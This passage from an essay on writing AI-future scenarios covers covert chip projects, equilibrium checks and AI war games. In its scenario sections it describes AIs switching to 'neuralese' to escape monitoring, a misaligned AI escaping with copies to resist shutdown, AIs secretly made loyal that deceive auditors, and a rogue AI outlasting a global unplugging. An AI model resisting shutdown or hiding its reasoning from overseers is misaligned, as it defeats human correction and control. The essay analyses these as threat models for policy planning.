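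Another reply is that liability could be one useful part of a larger package, and that a marginal policy may be worth having even if it doesn't change the ending of *AI 2027*. The project accepts this and says that scenario scrutiny is most useful for "grand plans". For a marginal policy, it suggests writing a scenario in which the policy does matter, then asking how likely that scenario is and how much the writer had to change the original to reach it. A cheap law that helps in one plausible future out of ten may well pass this test, but a law that helps only after four unlikely events in a row probably doesn't.

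### How many chips could a country hide?

A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A* thought that *AI 2040* contradicted itself, because they did not believe the world could have millions of AIs as good as top human experts for years without producing superintelligence. A reply on behalf of the team asked who would produce it. Under the plan, everyone can see the research done on legal computers, so the main remaining candidate is a covert project using chips that the inspectors never found.

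Most AI chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station supplies, so they are hard to hide. Customer records from the companies that design and make chips would help inspectors find the rest. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project team estimates that inspectors could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. But the AI Futures Project says that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects during the writing, and that the team is still very uncertain. This kind of disagreement is easy to miss in a jointly written scenario, because its writers can agree on every event while relying on different numbers.

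A government determined to cheat would use the hidden 1.5 per cent of chips to develop superintelligence in secret, so the public effort has to finish first. How long it has depends on how much a shortage of computing power slows an intelligence explosion. The team's best guess is that with 10 times less computing power the explosion would be 6 times slower, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8.

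For a rough idea of what happens with even less computing power, assume that every further tenfold cut slows the explosion by the same factor again. This is a power law. If a project has *k* times less computing power, then:

slowdown = 6^(log₁₀ *k*)

Having 1.5 per cent of the computing power means having about 67 times less. The base-10 logarithm of 67 is about 1.82, and 6 to the power of 1.82 is about 26. Replacing the 6 with 3.5 and then 8 gives the low and high ends of the range. The first row of this table is the team's own estimate, and the other rows are illustrative arithmetic.

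| Share of the computing power | Times less | Slowdown | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 6 | 3.5 to 8 |
| 5% | 20 | 10 | 5 to 15 |
| 3.3% | 30 | 14 | 6 to 22 |
| 1.5% | 67 | 26 | 10 to 44 |

If the explosion would take one year at full computing power, roughly as in *AI 2027*, a covert project slowed tenfold would need ten years, which is how long the plan delays superintelligence. On the central estimate, a covert project could finish within that time if inspectors missed more than about 5 per cent of the chips. But if a tenfold cut in computing power slows the explosion only 3.5 times, the limit falls to about 1.5 per cent, which is what the team already expects inspectors to miss.

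So the slowdown factor may matter as much as the search for hidden chips. The team says most of its uncertainty about this factor comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving now. Researchers can study that today, without a treaty or inspectors. Someone who started by asking whether a treaty would hold might take a long time to realize that the current rate of software progress matters.

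The arithmetic assumes that all the hidden chips belong to one project that uses them as efficiently as a leading company would. It also ignores wear. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement understood that most such chips break after about five years. If so, a project that needed 26 years would have to replace its chips several times. But the arithmetic also leaves out the new algorithms that the plan makes public, which a covert project could use.

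The 1.5 per cent is also a share of all the world's chips, and no company has all of them. If the leading company had 15 per cent before the deal, a project with 1.5 per cent would have a tenth as many. It would then go only about 6 times slower than that company.

The team's figures suggest a shorter time than 26 years, but still a long one. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate of "somewhere north of a decade" from the team's supplement on covert projects. The reply in the discussion of *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A* said that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading labs had before the deal, which gives 14 years in the table. The two estimates of the project's size are consistent if those labs had about 45 per cent of the world's AI chips. The reply gave a covert project around a 10 per cent chance of reaching the level of top human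 experts undetected before 2040.

That chance would be higher if the project could steal a strong model and start from there. According to a passage from *AI 2040* quoted by hardlyworking1, AI would by default go from the level of top experts to superintelligence in two months. Even if this went 26 times slower, it would take a little over four years, well within the plan's ten years. One theft could make the plan fail even if inspectors found nearly every chip. The team's open questions about covert projects include whether anyone can tell early on if theft is preventable, and how much a project could gain from distillation (training its own model to imitate a stronger one's outputs).

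The same reply gave about a 50 per cent chance that the deal dissolves or seriously weakens before 2040. On these numbers, what makes treaties last is a more important subquestion than how many chips a country can hide. Yet the team's list of suggested research has a section on covert projects and includes the rate at which deals decline only in a final list of other details. This may be because the team expects progress on covert projects to be easier, since it says that more work could significantly improve its analysis of them. It has also published a supplement on deal decline. Still, it would help to look at the probabilities first when choosing what to study next.

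The importance of hidden chips also depends on the plan. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader suggested destroying the machines that make advanced chips. A team member replied that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage in *AI 2040*, where everyone else has powerful AI too, but might gain a great deal in a world that had stopped developing AI. The reader thought the opposite, because a secret AI would have little to take over in a world without large data centres and robot factories, and a government building new ones would be easy to spot. The team member said it was not obvious who was right, even with the team's models. A writer who changes the plan should therefore revisit all the old subquestions, including those that seemed settled.

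### Three of Scott Alexander's updates

After working on *AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, published a list of things he had "updated on", meaning he had changed how strongly he believed them. The list can include both new ideas and old ones that he came to take more seriously. He does not say which are which, and without a record of what he believed beforehand, his reasons give only some indication.

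He came to expect that governments would become alarmed about AI-assisted hacking before AI-assisted bioterrorism, because AIs were improving especially fast at coding, hackers need no laboratory supplies, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. People had worried about both dangers before, so this looks like a familiar consideration that became more important. The consequences he drew from the order may have been newer. Governments alarmed by hacking would step in early, so some rules might already be in place by the time AI could help someone make a biological weapon.

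Alexander's update about open-weight models is probably the closest of the three to a new idea. Some people hope that open models will stop a few companies from gaining too much power. In the scenario, the leading companies are one to two years ahead of the best open models, which was already true according to Astral Codex Ten. The intelligence explosion also takes one to two years. So when the leaders pass the human level, the open models are only somewhat better than the best AIs available when he wrote in 2025, and they are too weak to compete with the superintelligence that follows. Fear of hacking might hold open models back further, if companies have to show that nobody can misuse a model before they release it.

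People who followed AI already knew about the lag. Its importance becomes clear when the writer compares it with the length of the explosion, much as the value of winning the race depends on how the lead compares with the time needed to reach superintelligence. If the explosion took ten years, open models with a two-year lag would still matter for most of it. The update is therefore no more reliable than the forecast of a fast explosion.

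He also came to see how AIs communicate as pivotal. Today's AIs do much of their reasoning in English, which people can read. In the ending where humanity loses control, the AIs switch to "neuralese", a language of numerical vectors in which they think and send each other messages. It is faster and richer than English, but researchers can no longer check whether the AIs are plotting. In the ending where humanity survives, the companies keep to English and accept less capable AIs. They also have older models, too weak to plot, monitor what the newer ones write.

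Alexander writes as if researchers would in any case debate whether to adopt neuralese, so the question was probably not new. But it went from a matter of engineering to one that survival might depend on. The two endings don't properly test whether it matters that much, because they also differ in whether the company slows down. A proper test would keep the race going, change only the language in which the AIs think, and rewrite the rest of the scenario. Alexander mentions that a simple, trustworthy AI may be able to translate neuralese by the time it works, in which case the change might make little difference.

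## How to find behaviour by an actor that nobody had considered

Rival companies, governments and customers stay passive in a forecast such as "AGI arrives in 2029 and a slow takeoff follows", because it has no moment at which they could react. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo complained that most serious conversation about the future is this abstract. People discuss how fast GDP will grow, or whether one AI project or several will lead.

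Plans can also leave out how other actors will behave. The AI Futures Project compares AI policy to planning an invasion. One general proposes to land everyone on the coast and drive towards the capital. Another specifies which army group will take which city by which date, and has one group dig in because he expects a counterattack. Only the second plan accounts for what the enemy might do. Someone who proposes an international agreement on AI safety may likewise forget that the countries signing it would otherwise be racing, and are probably looking for ways to break out of it.

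### The equilibrium check

The project suggests asking, "Is the world in equilibrium?" It is if every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given its constraints and what the others are doing. In an *equilibrium check*, the writer looks for any actor that has a better move than the one the scenario gives it. The writer should then either let the actor make that move or explain why it doesn't.

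The writer lists the actors and notes what each one wants, knows and can do in each period. The writer then looks for better moves, tells each actor what the others have just done, and asks what it would do next. Finally, the writer looks for people and organisations who are affected by the events but not yet in the story.

Here is how the notes might look for the invented example in which the American and Chinese governments ban large training runs on 1 August 2028. They cover July and assume that the negotiations are public.

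| Actor | Wants | Knows | Can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company | To stay ahead | The ban starts on 1 August | Hurry its training run, or plan other uses for its chips |
| Closest rival, four months behind | To catch up | The ban will stop the leader's run | Lobby over the size limit |
| White House | A response that voters will notice by November | Little about what idle chips can do | Ban large runs, send inspectors, or just make a speech |
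| Beijing | Not to lose the race | It is behind | Keep to the ban, or train in secret |
| Chip supplier | To go on selling | Its biggest customers will soon have idle chips | Look for buyers in countries outside the ban |

In the specimen, the leading company waits for the ban and halts its run that day. With a month's notice, it might rush to finish a smaller model before the ban. All we learn about the closest rival is how far behind it is. But the rival would want a size limit low enough to stop the leader's run and high enough to allow its own, so the two companies would have reason to fight over the limit.

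The chip supplier doesn't appear in the specimen. If it starts selling to countries that haven't signed the deal, the two governments have to decide whether to restrict exports or bring more countries in. The writer then has another round of moves to work out. A writer doing this alone is still limited to moves they can think of, which is one reason to have other people play the actors.

### Companies that fall behind

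In his unpublished OpenAI scenario, which he described in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo saw that companies would start calling for safety rules once they no longer expected to win, even if they had learned nothing new about the dangers.

Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a company and complying with a proposed safety rule costs it 10. The race is then worth 100 times the company's chance of winning, minus 10 if the rule is in force.

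| | Chance without the rule | Worth | Chance with the rule | Worth after costs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 60% | 60 | 50% | 40 | −20 |
| Follower | 10% | 10 | 35% | 25 | +15 |

The leader opposes the rule and the follower supports it. With these values, a company gains from a rule only if the rule raises its chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. A follower whose chance rose from 10 to 15 per cent would oppose the rule too. So a company that is behind will want a rule only if it holds the leader back.

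The leader might want a different rule. Suppose a security standard would cost every company 10, but would slow the follower enough to raise the leader's chance of winning from 60 to 75 per cent. The race would then be worth 65 to the leader, up from 60, so the leader would support the standard. Asking which rules each company would call for is therefore more useful than asking whether it favours regulation.

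The example also leaves out another actor. The two companies' chances add up to 70 per cent without the rule and 85 per cent with it, so someone else's chance falls by 15 points. If that is a third company that also has to comply, it will side with the leader. If the third company is abroad and doesn't have to comply, there is no obvious reason for its chance to fall, and the follower may gain less than the table assumes.

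If the leader keeps its intelligence explosion secret, followers may go on opposing rules that would help them. A leader that expects followers to support those rules once they learn of the explosion therefore has another reason for secrecy, and a rule requiring companies to disclose their progress could change who supports and who opposes every later rule.

### A country that expects to come second

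On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander applies similar reasoning to states. He imagines that Russia has no nuclear weapons and hears that America will have them next year. Russia can surrender or make a desperate attempt to destroy the American programme. If America already has the weapons and knows Russia is a year from getting them, it can strike while it is sure to win, or give up its advantage and live through the Cold War. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted America to strike in 1947.

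If superintelligence gives a large advantage to the country that gets it first, a country about to come second has a strong incentive to stop its rival from getting there first. Alexander supposes that America is on track to get superintelligence three months before China, and that everybody realises this ahead of time. China might give up, or do something dramatic such as attacking American data centres. In the best case, the danger leads to a deal, perhaps for a peaceful international AI effort. A forecast that only has America winning by three months leaves out how China might react beforehand.

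Another invented example helps explain why a deal might become possible. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to whichever country gets it first and nothing to the other, and China has a 10 per cent chance of getting it first. The race is then worth 90 to America and 10 to China. China would accept a deal worth 70 to America and 30 to China, but America would refuse it.

Now suppose that China can sabotage American data centres, and that the damaged race that follows is worth 50 to America and 20 to China. China prefers the deal to sabotage, and sabotage to an ordinary race. If America believes this, it has to choose between the deal, which is worth 70 to it, and the damaged race, which is worth 50, so it accepts the deal.

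This depends on the threat being credible. If American retaliation would leave China with only 5, China would do better to keep racing, and America could safely refuse the deal. Each side would also have to believe it could check whether the other was keeping to the agreement. Alexander leaves readers to decide how likely the deal is. He identifies a period in which China has a decision to make, and a writer who skips that period may miss both the war and the treaty.

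### Chatbots and their users

The section of *What 2026 looks like* on "chatbot class consciousness" is an example of a writer letting ordinary actors respond to each other several times. The name refers to the Marxist idea of a class becoming aware of its position in society. In the story, hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots by 2026, and they ask about the chatbots' feelings and desires millions of times a day. Some think they are talking to a person, some want to expose the chatbot as shallow, and others are curious.

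At first the chatbots give inconsistent answers, which embarrasses the companies, so they begin to reward a consistent story in training. Each time an answer offends some group, people share screenshots of it, and the company changes the training to produce a more acceptable answer.

Some companies also train their chatbots not to claim feelings or desires. Users find these chatbots boring and look for ways around the restriction, for example by asking about "anticipation of negative reward" instead of pain. The companies compromise by letting a chatbot talk about its equivalents of feelings after it has said that the subject is speculative and provided links to scientific discussion. Some chief executives also try to stop their chatbots from saying things that might encourage higher taxes or heavier regulation. Many of their employees object, and the executives succeed only some of the time.

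None of these steps requires an unusual actor or technology. But someone forecasting chatbot sales in the abstract could have predicted the hundreds of millions of users without considering what those users would talk about.

Another round of the equilibrium check would have been useful, though. Dissatisfied users put pressure on a company mainly by leaving, so they need another company to switch to. If a few companies have all the best models, each might keep its chatbot dull as long as the others do. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he now thinks he probably put too much weight on market forces.

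### A chief executive who wants to keep control

Writers who suspect that a scenario has neglected an actor can write another that focuses on that actor. In one ending of *AI 2027*, misaligned AIs escape human control. In the other, the government partly nationalises AI, and OpenBrain's chief executive becomes one of several people on an oversight committee. He doesn't seize power in either ending. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) is a scenario in which he does.

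In Kastner's story, the chief executive realises in July 2027 that superintelligence is close and that the government will soon want control of it. Before it acts, he secretly has the company's AIs made loyal to himself. When the president later creates an oversight committee, its members wrongly believe that they share control. Eventually the chief executive holds the real power, and the president has little.

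In *AI 2027*, the oversight committee helps bring about the ending in which humanity survives, but in this scenario it arrives after the decisive step. Solving alignment doesn't save the situation either, because the AIs reliably pursue the goals that the chief executive gave them.

The AI Futures Project team's estimates of the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator range from 2 to 20 per cent, assuming that AIs don't take over themselves. The chance is higher if a small group can do it together. The story also requires that one company and one country have a commanding lead, that the chief executive is hungry for power, and that developers can give AIs the goals they intend while nobody else can confidently check those goals. The project admits some tension in that last assumption, because developers who can't check an AI's goals may have trouble setting them.

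Kastner's story also extends the case of the trailing companies. The heads of rival companies distrust OpenBrain's chief executive and demand that their own AIs audit his. The government agrees, but by then his AI is capable enough to deceive the auditors. When the rivals still object, officials attribute this to envy, and they are partly right. Nobody may believe companies that gain from raising an alarm, even when the companies are right.

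A commenter on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* questioned whether subtle manipulation, such as adjusting social media algorithms, could multiply a chief executive's odds of becoming dictator by more than ten. If the odds started at one in a thousand, a tenfold increase would raise them only to one in a hundred. The commenter called this a low-confidence guess, and manipulation is only part of what the AI does in the story.

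The chief executive also has a reason not to try. He can't inspect the AI's goals, so he can't tell whether it is loyal to him or is using him and will turn on him later. He would have to be unreasonably confident to go ahead. The project hopes that this might deter people in his position, so the seizure of power may itself fail an equilibrium check. The project also thinks a sufficiently concerned government could prevent such a plot more easily than it could prevent misalignment. The government would have to require transparency early, and establish oversight of everyone at the company, including its head, before AIs can conceal their goals.

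The worry is much older than the scenario. Court documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman include an email in which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned against creating "an AGI dictatorship". Kastner began with a known danger and worked out how other actors would respond, so his scenario is weak evidence that writing scenarios reveals behaviour nobody had considered. In a cross-post, he presents his AI Futures Project scenario as one of a few plausible stories that he considers about equally likely.

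In a comment, Kokotajlo suggested several more versions. The person seizing power could be the American president, or the members of the oversight committee could fight among themselves. Two or three companies could be similarly strong, with only some of them led by power-hungry people. Or the company's leadership could know about the AI's loyalties, so there would be no secrecy. Different people would have a chance to object in each version.

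### An AI that resists being shut down

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain discovers that its most capable AI, Agent-4, is misaligned and shuts it down. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores what would happen if Agent-4 foresaw this and didn't accept it. The scenario also gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, Elaris Labs and NeuroMorph, only one month behind. It keeps the dates of *AI 2027*, because changing too many things at once would make it hard to tell what caused the differences. Its smaller changes include a somewhat more competent American government.

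The two trailing companies merge to catch up with OpenBrain, an option that companies in their position have besides calling for rules. The government has the leading AIs test each other for misalignment, then orders OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4. But Agent-4 has already allied with China's leading AI, and copies of Agent-4 survive outside the company. For the first time, America falls behind China. Agent-4 then offers its help to dozens of other governments, which have no comparable AI and fear American dominance.

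The shutdown therefore settles much less than it does in *AI 2027*. Governments that had no part in the shutdown must also choose whether to trust a fugitive AI or accept falling behind. In the discussion of the scenario, the AI Futures Project author describes a later arms-control treaty that includes a secret agreement among the AIs to share resources.

The author thinks that most of the scenario's value comes from raising considerations and outlining a general trajectory. One reader had found little written about a "last gasp", in which an AI fights back when it learns that humans will soon rein it in, and was glad that the scenario covered it. As with the chief executive, the author chose this behaviour before writing. The author is more likely to have discovered the merger and the appeal to other governments while writing, but there is no record of what the author expected beforehand.

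Readers also ran equilibrium checks. One thought the Chinese AI trusted Agent-4 too quickly, since Agent-4 was more intelligent and had a record of hiding its aims. The author replied that the Chinese AI expected to lose to an American one and was taking its only chance, much like Alexander's second-place state. But he agreed that a slower, more cautious merger would probably have been more rational, and said he had made it abrupt partly to keep the story short.

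Another reader asked why suspicious countries would sign the treaty. The author gave two reasons: they would otherwise face powerlessness or war, and the AIs urging them to sign would be superhumanly persuasive. Readers can check the first reason by comparing each country's options. The second is less satisfactory, because superhuman persuasion could explain almost any decision. If a step in the scenario depends on such persuasion, the writer should check whether the actor would still have reason to agree without it.

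### Could the government take over the companies?

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* thought the plan had overlooked an obvious move by the American government. In the story, both presidential candidates try out increasingly dramatic ideas about AI. The reader asked why the winner wouldn't simply take over the AI companies, since many voters dislike them and the candidate with the simplest solution might win. The reader said the legal authority comes from past nationalisations and the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry. The reader added that America had once banned alcohol, which was at least as drastic.

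The reader also doubted that a government that feared superintelligence enough to make a deal with China would still leave it in private hands. None of the authors had answered the comment by 28 July 2026, but Kokotajlo addressed a related question in an interview recorded on 27 and 28 July. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report him saying that it would be terrible for a few chief executives, "or maybe one president", to control giant armies of AIs. Under the plan, each country regulates its own companies and everyone can verify what the others are doing.

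That explains why the plan avoids a takeover, but not why a president who could gain votes and power from one would hold back. A fair reply would be that the plan assumes good choices by the United States. But then the plan depends on a president turning down a popular option, and readers should be told this plainly.

Other scenarios by the same team include similar government moves. The government partly nationalises AI in one ending of *AI 2027*, and in the scenario with competing AIs, the president uses the Defense Production Act to transfer most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. A branch of *AI 2040* that starts with a government takeover of the leading AI would be worth writing. A government that owned the leading AI might be less willing to publish its research or let other countries catch up, and the plan relies on both.

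### Leaders who act against their interests

The main weakness of the equilibrium check is that people don't always do what is best for them. A reader of the AI Futures Project's article on scenario scrutiny wrote that the idea "really goes out the window with people like Trump", citing tariffs and incoherent export controls. The reader imagined Xi Jinping publicly insulting Trump over AI, which would barely change America's interests but might change its policy a great deal. They concluded that forecasters should not treat a nation as a rational actor unless it has a stable record of behaving like one.

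A footnote in the article had already made some allowance for this. Actors may fail to serve their interests because they can't coordinate, don't know something or haven't considered every possibility. But if the world isn't in equilibrium, according to the footnote, the scenario should give the reasons explicitly. The footnote doesn't mention pride or whim, but a writer can treat them the same way, by stating the reason so that readers can dispute it. For example, "The president cancels the talks" becomes "The president cancels the talks because Xi insulted him, although he needs a deal before the election."

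Treating the leader rather than the nation as the actor often helps too. The reader who predicted a government takeover said that politicians follow "a different rationality" from the one that policy experts expect, but that reader's argument was about what a candidate would gain by promising a takeover. A president who wants votes, loyalty and respect may behave quite predictably even when that behaviour harms the country.

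This solution is easy to abuse. A writer who can give a leader any desire at any time can make every move look rational, so the check will never reveal a mistake. The writer should therefore note what each leader wants before working out the moves, and keep to it throughout. If the president is too proud to accept an insult in October, he shouldn't calmly accept a worse one in December just because the writer needs the treaty to survive.

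Actors may also be passive because they aren't paying attention. In the scenario with competing AIs, an AI's software change kills four hospital patients, and the deaths help turn the public and the government against the AI companies. A reader objected in the AI Futures Project's comments that people would forget the deaths within days. The author expected a stronger reaction, partly because of job losses, but thought it plausible that people would not care until it was too late. A writer who gives every actor a clever response to every event may make them far more alert than real actors would be.

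When a leader's mood could change the outcome, writing both versions is safer. In the specimen, the White House might keep to the ban through the November election or abandon it in October after an insult from Beijing. If it abandons the ban, the leading company can restart its halted run at once, and the writer must work out whether Beijing, still behind, would offer another deal or try to stop that run by force.

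## How role-play supplies moves a single writer misses

A writer who runs an equilibrium check alone will find only the better moves that they can think of themselves. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, described this limit in "The Role of War Games and Exercises", a chapter of the 1987 book *Managing Nuclear Operations*. He wrote that nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him".

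In the longer passage in *Thomas Schelling: a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020), Schelling says he also likes games because they hold people's attention and let players try out policies they would not want to propose seriously. But he thought neither advantage ruled out reaching the same insights by ordinary analysis. He thought some insights need a game because a person cannot list the things that would never occur to them.

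Role-play has two advantages over asking a colleague to comment on a draft, though either would satisfy the argument, which shows only that a writer needs other people. A colleague reads events that the writer has already chosen, and mostly judges whether they are plausible. Someone playing a chip supplier has half an hour to work out how to keep selling chips after two governments have banned the largest training runs. Players also know less than a writer does. A writer who knows that the American president is sincere may have the Chinese government believe his promise without noticing the assumption. Someone playing the Chinese government doesn't know whether he is sincere, and may want proof.

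In a publication about its own gaming work, RAND traces the hotline between Washington and Moscow to a game it held in 1961.

### How a tabletop exercise works

In June 2025, the AI researcher Steven Adler published *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, about a tabletop exercise based on *AI 2027*. A dozen people took part, including one who played the American president, another who played his chief of staff, and a man who represented everybody who works on AI safety. Each 30-minute round stood for a few months, during which AI improved at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. A facilitator from the *AI 2027* team guided the game, but the players chose their own moves and could reach an ending the team had not written.

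Adler played the AI and began by rolling dice to determine its goals. His character wasn't evil, but it would choose its own survival over doing right by humanity. A writer normally picks the AI's goals and may pick ones that suit the plot. A player who rolls for the goals can't choose them, and has to work out what an AI with those goals would do.

Adler noted that his plans were probably worse than anything a superintelligence could devise. So if the humans win the game, that is weak evidence that humans could beat a real superintelligence. If the AI wins, that is better evidence of danger, because a smarter AI could find the same plan. But this holds only if the facilitator was right that the plan would work.

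*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes *Intelligence Rising*, a game with stricter rules. Two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn covers two years. A team divides its research effort among technologies on a fixed chart and chooses two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of. With only two actions, teams have to leave some problems alone. They commit to their moves before learning what the others have chosen, and they can keep moves secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, using dice and each team's scores for military, cyber and "soft" power.

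Hidden moves can change a story, as in this example using the invented ban of 1 August 2028. Suppose that in the July round the leading company secretly rushes to finish a smaller model before the ban, while Beijing secretly moves some chips to a third country. The facilitator gives American intelligence a 30 per cent chance of finding the chips and rolls a ten-sided die, on which 1, 2 or 3 means success. It lands on 2, so the White House must decide whether to expose China and lose a treaty that voters like. The company hopes that nobody investigates what happened in July, because that could reveal its own secret move.

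The writer still has to turn a game's moves into a scenario. Kokotajlo told Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that his team considered using the events of one game as the plot of *AI 2027*. They decided instead to write the scenario from scratch and take inspiration from the games. This was sensible, because dice, time pressure and the players' moods all affect how a game goes.

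For each surprising move, someone should write down who made it, what that player wanted and what they knew at the time. The writer can then look for the same point in the draft and check whether the actor there would have the same reason to make it. If so, the writer adds the move and rewrites the later periods.

### What players did with a lie detector

The *AI 2027* team held about 25 games. In the one that produced the lie detector, mildly superhuman AIs were running all the research and thinking at 50 times human speed, so the team thought the AIs could probably build one.

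At the time, the American president was negotiating a treaty with China, and each president's advisers wanted to know how they could trust the other country to comply. Questioning both countries' leaders every day addressed this, because a country could then cheat only if its own chain of command didn't notice. This made a treaty that had looked impossible worth signing.

The coup and countercoup happened because the president also used the lie detector on his own side, which exposed people who had only been pretending to support him. A writer looking for a way to verify a treaty might have thought of the lie detector and stopped there, but the person playing the president had other problems that it could help solve.

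Kokotajlo was struck by how fast the invention could bring on a huge crisis or make worldwide coordination possible. He thought either could happen almost at once rather than over decades.

A written draft could develop the idea further by having leaders deliberately avoid learning what their subordinates were doing, so that they could truthfully deny any cheating. If AIs design the device, both governments also have to trust those AIs. A misaligned AI could sabotage the treaty by making honest ministers look like liars.

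### A strike that stopped working

Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, adapted the *AI 2027* exercise. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw and played governments, AI companies, meat producers, campaigners, funders and the media for three hours. The game had four rounds, and its scenario opened in January 2029 with China exporting an AI-run system for raising caged chickens.

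The European Union refused to import the chicken, so China offered a cage-free version. Meanwhile, animal rights campaigners organised vegan employees at a large AI company to strike over the use of its technology in farming. The strike worked briefly. Then American companies developed AGI, which made the strikers replaceable, and the government ordered the company to fire them.

The strike raises a consideration that applies well beyond farming. Employees' leverage to stop an AI company from doing something dangerous shrinks as AI learns to do their jobs, so they need to get any binding commitment from the company early. A list of possible checks on AI companies could include employee protests without showing that they become less effective as AI improves.

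In the same game, a frustrated donor tried to assassinate the American president. A real donor might do this, but players know that the game will end in an hour or two and that they won't go to prison. Before adding such a move to a scenario, the writer should ask what the character expected to gain from it, and leave it out if the only answer is that it made the game more exciting.

The participants were struck that an earlier run of the animal welfare game had ended the same way, with the United States and China close to war and animal welfare pushed aside. This might show that such a conflict is hard to avoid, or it might reflect the rules and the starting scenario of an AI race that both games shared. Sentient Futures says that next time it would make players spend more of their actions on animals.

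### One cautious government, two endings

In two AI Futures games, one government was unusually competent and unusually worried about AI. In the first game, it was the American government, which led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, it was the Chinese government, and the AIs won easily.

The difference in bargaining power is a plausible explanation. Without a deal, the United States expects to win the race, though with some risk of an AI takeover. China expects to lose, so it will accept almost any American offer that gives it a share of the future. A Chinese offer is worth much less to an American government and a leading company that don't fear a takeover. In the second game, China couldn't even get support from economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States.

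Kokotajlo thought that China could have played more boldly and pressed for a deal sooner, although the game started only about nine months before superintelligence. For example, China could have credibly threatened to sabotage American data centres. If one group of players doesn't find a winning move, that is weak evidence that none exists. The person playing the AI also drew its goals at random, so the AIs may have had different goals in the two games.

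The second game also produced useful subquestions. Missile strikes destroyed many of the world's data centres, which made Taiwan, the maker of most advanced chips, even more important. Suppose the world has 20 million AI chips and Taiwan makes 500,000 a month, or 2.5 per cent of the total. If strikes destroy 18 million chips, a month's production equals 25 per cent of what is left, and whoever controls the factories can rebuild fastest. Chip production could also become more important without a war if a much better kind of AI needed a new type of chip.

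The role-play also included a power struggle inside an American AI company. The AIs partly wanted to follow their published rules, which told them to obey the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. The players therefore had to ask who physically controlled the computers and could write those instructions, which an organisation chart would not have shown.

In a game described in *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, an AI openly went rogue and the players had every server in the world unplugged. They still lost, because the shutdown took a few months and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. The delay is a useful consideration for anyone planning an emergency shutdown. The defeat is less certain, since it rested on the players' shared opinion that the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone from those computers.

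### Patterns in 43 games

The *Intelligence Rising* study covers 43 game sessions, while most accounts of AI games cover one or two. The sessions were held between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasted almost 200 hours in total. At least 39 of them included some players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

The evidence is weaker than these numbers suggest. Facilitators were supposed to fill in a form about the main events after each game, but the researchers had forms for only 17 games. For the study, each of the three facilitators reread the forms from their own games and listed answers to three questions, about lessons for policymakers, recurring behaviour and changes in their own views. They then sorted their answers into groups in a session led by the fourth author. The results are therefore mainly what three people remembered about a game they had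 designed, run and discussed with each other for years. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these limitations.

The recurring behaviour in the games fell into twelve clusters. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events, and teams that had neglected security often discovered late in the game that they had lost their lead. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from deploying the most advanced AI. Scott Alexander reached the same possibility by reasoning about a country that expects to come second, and the games provide evidence that people in that position do choose to attack, at least in a simulated war.

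The side in second place launched these attacks partly because it feared living under its rival's values for ever. This led the facilitators to think that an earlier agreement to keep every government independent, whoever built the AI first, would remove part of the reason to attack. Over the years, they became more willing to accept China winning the race if such an agreement protected Western countries.

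Some of the patterns probably owe a lot to the rules.

| What players often did | Rule that encouraged it |
|---|---|
| Companies moved faster than governments could regulate them | The designers set the pace so that this would happen unless governments acted early |
| Teams hacked each other | Every team had a score for cyber power, and building it up could help a state win |
| A country broke an agreement to slow down | The facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply or defect |
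| The world became less stable | New AI products created "concerns" that players had to spend actions to fix |

The secret question about defection, for example, lets the facilitator put cheating on the agenda, whereas a real government that signs a treaty may never hold a meeting about whether to break it. Averch and Lavin (1964), in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, had already treated how a game's structure affects decisions as a subject for study, after three experiments with crisis games at RAND.

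Most worryingly, no team ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns. The facilitator offered this choice in almost every game, and many players knew the risks well. But it usually came up near the end, when players had no turns left to benefit from waiting. Real leaders have to live in the world afterwards, which may make them more careful. Players sometimes agreed to pause development earlier, and those games often went better.

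Building up cyber power also sometimes seemed to upset the other side more than building up armed forces did, a pattern less obvious from the rules. The facilitators suggest this may be because a team can develop cyber weapons in secret, while armies grow in public. Someone writing about an arms race might concentrate on tanks and missiles because they are easier to picture.

### Do role-players choose what real people chose?

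A move that is new to the writer may still be one that no real government would make. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested whether role-play helps people predict decisions in conflicts. For *Role thinking* (2011), they used nine real conflicts, including one in which Dutch artists occupied a museum to keep their government support. They disguised the details and asked people to pick from a short list the decision that the parties had actually made.

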